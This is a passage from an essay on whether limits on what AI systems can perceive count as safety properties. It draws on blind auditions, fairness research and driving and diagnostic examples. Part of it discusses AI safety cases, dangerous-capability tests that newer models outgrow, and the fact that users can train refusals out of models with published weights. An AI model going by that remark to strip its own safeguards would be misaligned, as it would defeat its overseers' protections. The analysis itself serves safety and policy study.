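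The experiment is a serious warning, but it doesn't count against every limit on perception. The laws hid a fact that could have cleared an individual applicant, but left names visible, and employers used those as a proxy for the hidden fact. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, a summary of their research, Agan and Starr call the policy counterproductive for reducing racial disparity if it is used alone. They suggest combining it with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with tax credits for employers who hire people with records. Another remedy would be to hide names too, as long as the rest of the application doesn't reveal race.

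### Orchestras that audition behind a screen

From the 1970s, most leading American orchestras began to hold early rounds of auditions behind a screen, to hide nearly everything about the player except the music. Some rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, which could reveal whether the player was a man or a woman. In others, the personnel manager asked women to take off their shoes and made the sound of footsteps for them.

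Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight orchestras to see whether the screen helped women. The table shows the share of players who advanced or, in the final, won. It includes only musicians who played the same kind of round both with and without a screen.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
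| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

The paper became famous for its claim that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final severalfold. Faye Flam reported in The Japan Times (2019) that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how the researchers had calculated the 50%. Goldin replied that it came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The first row of the table gives almost the same figure, since 28.6% is 48% more than 19.3%. The claim about finals appears to rest on four wins in 17 attempts with a screen and two in 23 without one.

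After adjusting for differences between individual musicians and between auditions, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women by about 11 percentage points in these preliminaries and 33 points in finals, but hurt them by about 24 points in semifinals. The effect on being hired was about one point and not statistically significant, though one point would still be a large improvement because fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition. They acknowledged that some of their results were not significant and that the semifinal result went against their conclusion.

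The critique *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* argues that the data show nothing reliable. It notes that one regression table contains at least eight tests, and that correcting for this raises the smallest p-value from 0.042 to 0.33. It adds that men did relatively better behind the screen when the comparison included all musicians rather than just those who had auditioned both with and without it. Goldin and Rouse had suggested that the screen might attract a different group of women, but they could not demonstrate this.

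The critics are right that the auditions can prove little. But a study too small to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and later evidence gives the screen some support. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) examines auditions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. Juries who could see the players tended to favour whichever sex was in the majority on that instrument. When a screen hid the players, the minority sex did better. The researchers assume that juries pick the best player when a screen is used. They suggest that musicians in the minority on their instrument have already survived tougher selection during their training.

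Similar results have appeared for other groups and professions. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after adopting blind auditions. The Japan Times reports that after astronomers' names were removed from requests to use the Hubble Space Telescope, women's requests were approved at a higher rate than men's for the first time in the 18 years of records. Researchers from lesser-known institutions also got more time.

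The audition screen and the ban-the-box laws differ mainly in the information they left people to judge by. Juries could still hear the performance, which is the best evidence of how well someone plays. Employers who couldn't ask about convictions knew less about the criminal records they cared about, but could still see applicants' names, which can suggest race.

### Fairness through awareness

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) reject "fairness through blindness", the practice of ignoring a protected characteristic, because other data often contain the same information, which they call a redundant encoding. For example, deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because others may be able to infer it from who his friends are.

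Blindness can also lead to bad choices when a feature means different things in different groups. In one of the paper's examples, the most talented students in a minority group study engineering and the less talented ones study finance, while the reverse is true in the majority. A firm that doesn't know this and recruits finance students will pick the wrong people from the minority, even if it hires the same share of each group.

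Dwork and colleagues propose that similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. Let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities of each decision for person *x*, and *D* the distance between two sets of probabilities. The system is fair if, for every pair of people:

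*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

If two loan applicants have a distance of 0.1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. The difficult part is choosing the distance measure, *d*. The researchers would like a regulator or civil rights group to set it in public, and they accept that it may be only society's best approximation. To compare an engineer from the minority with a financier from the majority, whoever sets *d* has to know each person's group.

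Blindness can also prevent people from helping a disadvantaged group. Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) describes a trial in which more than 2,000 managers in the Australian Public Service chose candidates from written applications. Hiding the applicants' sex made women less likely to be shortlisted, apparently because many senior managers had been slightly favoring women. Goldin and Rouse suggested a similar explanation for their odd result in the semifinals. Whether a blind procedure is better in such cases depends on whether the preference was justified.

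To check a system for bias against a group, someone also has to know who belongs to that group, but the system itself need not have that information. Dwork and colleagues note that their method can certify a classifier as fair using data that the classifier never receives. They also separate the vendor that wants to classify people from a trusted party that holds their data. The orchestras did something similar when only the personnel manager knew which name belonged to which number.

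### Limits that wear away

Capability limits that depend on a model being weak rarely last. Clymer and colleagues think tests for dangerous abilities can provide strong evidence of safety, but that these tests scale poorly to more capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that developers will need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous thresholds.

This has already begun to happen with AI that can do research. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's models had become too capable for most of the tests of whether they could work alone, so the report's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, after reviewing the same section of the company's August report, METR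 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold.

Limits on perception probably weaken in the same way. A general model can learn to estimate age or recognise an expression without anyone intending to teach it, and some of the face analysis features that Microsoft withdrew have come back through such a model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can train away its refusals. An insurer that can't get a health estimate from one product may download another.

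Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety by showing that a system is far from having an ability, and monitoring the system after release. For perception, testers could try easier versions of the task. If a network can't tell toddlers from pensioners in clear photographs, it is unlikely to pick out 15-year-olds in the rain. Test results should have an expiry date, because an update or a new set of labelled images could change them.

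The difference between kinds of limit matters more when a model's weights are published, because publication weakens any safeguard that consists of a refusal but can't add a camera to a device that has none. Publication also means that a limit protects people only from the system that has it. A landlord whose door sensor can't recognise faces can still buy a camera, unless a law or the price stops him.

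### Four ways to handle a sensitive feature

Designers have more choices than perceiving a feature or being blind to it. The table compares four of them.

| Option | Example | What misuse would require | Can someone check for bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensing the feature | A beam of light that counts visitors | New hardware or records from elsewhere | Only with separately collected data |
| Sensing it, then discarding it | Blurring faces before a model sees a picture | A changed setting, or a copy saved before the blurring | Only with a sample kept for the purpose |
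| Perceiving it under a use restriction | A car that estimates age but may not use it to choose a victim | A changed rule, a trick or a theft | Yes |
| Perceiving it only for audit | A list of names that the jury never sees | Cooperation between the auditor and the operator, or a theft from the auditor | Yes |

Not sensing a feature such as age is the safest option when the system doesn't need it for anything useful, but a poor one when the feature affects how well the system works. If a car detects children less reliably than adults, its maker won't fix the problem by refusing to collect ages, and nobody will know the problem exists.

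Discarding works well if it happens inside the sensor and leaves no copy. A counting camera might turn each picture into a number and delete the picture before sending anything to the shop. But the camera still captures faces, so a new version of the software could keep them. An inspector therefore has to trust future updates as well as today's code.

A use restriction keeps all the benefits of perceiving the feature, which makes it the best choice when those benefits are large. Doctors need to know a patient's age, and a blind man wants to know when his sister comes into the room. The restriction needs an outside enforcer, because the operator may have a reason to break it.

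If a system perceives a feature only for audit, it can't use that feature to protect individuals, but its developers can find and correct unequal errors. Such audits usually require far less data than people fear. If a detector misses around 10% of children, a carmaker needs labelled data on roughly 400 children to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. The children could be volunteers with parental consent.

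### When a limit deserves the name

A limit on perception should count as a safety property only if it is robust, verifiable and narrow, and gives up little benefit. Many existing limits fail at least one of these conditions.

To judge whether a limit is robust, testers should assume, as in an inability argument, that a skilled opponent has the complete system and can retrain it. They should also assume that the opponent can use proxies for the missing feature and link the output to other records. The limit is robust if restoring the feature would still require something expensive that the opponent lacks, such as a new sensor or a database. A limit fails this test if the operator can restore the feature by changing a setting.

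A limit is verifiable if an outsider can confirm it without relying on the company's word. The best way to confirm it is to inspect the hardware. For software, testers can train a classifier on everything the system keeps and measure how well it predicts the feature the system is not supposed to perceive. An AUROC close to 0.5 is good evidence that little information about the feature remains, provided the same method succeeds on data known to contain it. Without that comparison, the score could just be the result of a bad classifier.

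A limit on perception is narrow if it stops the system from perceiving the feature but leaves its other abilities intact. A scanner too blurred to show a patient's sex might also miss a tumour, in which case the limit would not be narrow.

The last condition requires weighing the benefits people lose against the misuse the limit prevents. Suppose the limit reduces the chance of some misuse by *r*, the misuse would do harm *H*, and the lost benefits are worth *B*. The limit is worthwhile when *r* × *H* is greater than *B*. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but the comparison still rules out some limits. If another company will soon sell the same estimate, *r* is close to zero, and even a small loss to blind users outweighs the harm prevented. The calculation must also include statistical discrimination, because hiding a fact that would clear someone can add to the harm.

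### Status in a crash and race in a scan

Retraining the networks of a car that has no face recognition and no access to records about people would not be enough to make it follow the rule "if a crash is unavoidable, spare the person of higher status", because a person's status isn't visible. Clothes are a poor guide to status, and software doesn't recognise even a suit very reliably. To do better, a carmaker would need a gallery of named faces and a file of people's jobs or incomes, and the car would have to find a match in the second or two before impact. A government that holds such records could supply them, so the limit protects less well against a state than against a carmaker or a thief.

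An inspector can check that the car carries no such database and that its steering doesn't depend on an answer from outside. The inspector can also dress one test dummy in a suit and another in rags, swap them, and see whether the car changes course. The limit is narrow, since the car still detects both people. The car also loses almost nothing, because it doesn't need to know a pedestrian's income to protect anyone. This limit should count as a safety property, and an engineer who wants to connect the car to an identity database should have to justify it as carefully as removing a brake.

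A hospital might try to stop its diagnostic software from applying the rule "if the patient is Black, require stronger evidence of disease" by withholding the patient's race. This limit isn't robust, because networks can recognise race from the X-ray itself, even at low resolution. Testers can check whether the software is blind to race, and they would quickly find that it isn't. Blurring the X-ray enough to hide race would probably hide signs of disease too, so a stronger limit would not be narrow.

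If the hospital enforces the limit by deleting race from its records altogether, it can no longer check whether the software misses more disease in Black patients. Since a network can encode race without using it, the hospital should test whether race changes the diagnoses instead of trying to prove that the network cannot detect race. It can withhold race from the software and still keep it in a separate file for auditors, who would compare missed diagnoses and false alarms between groups.
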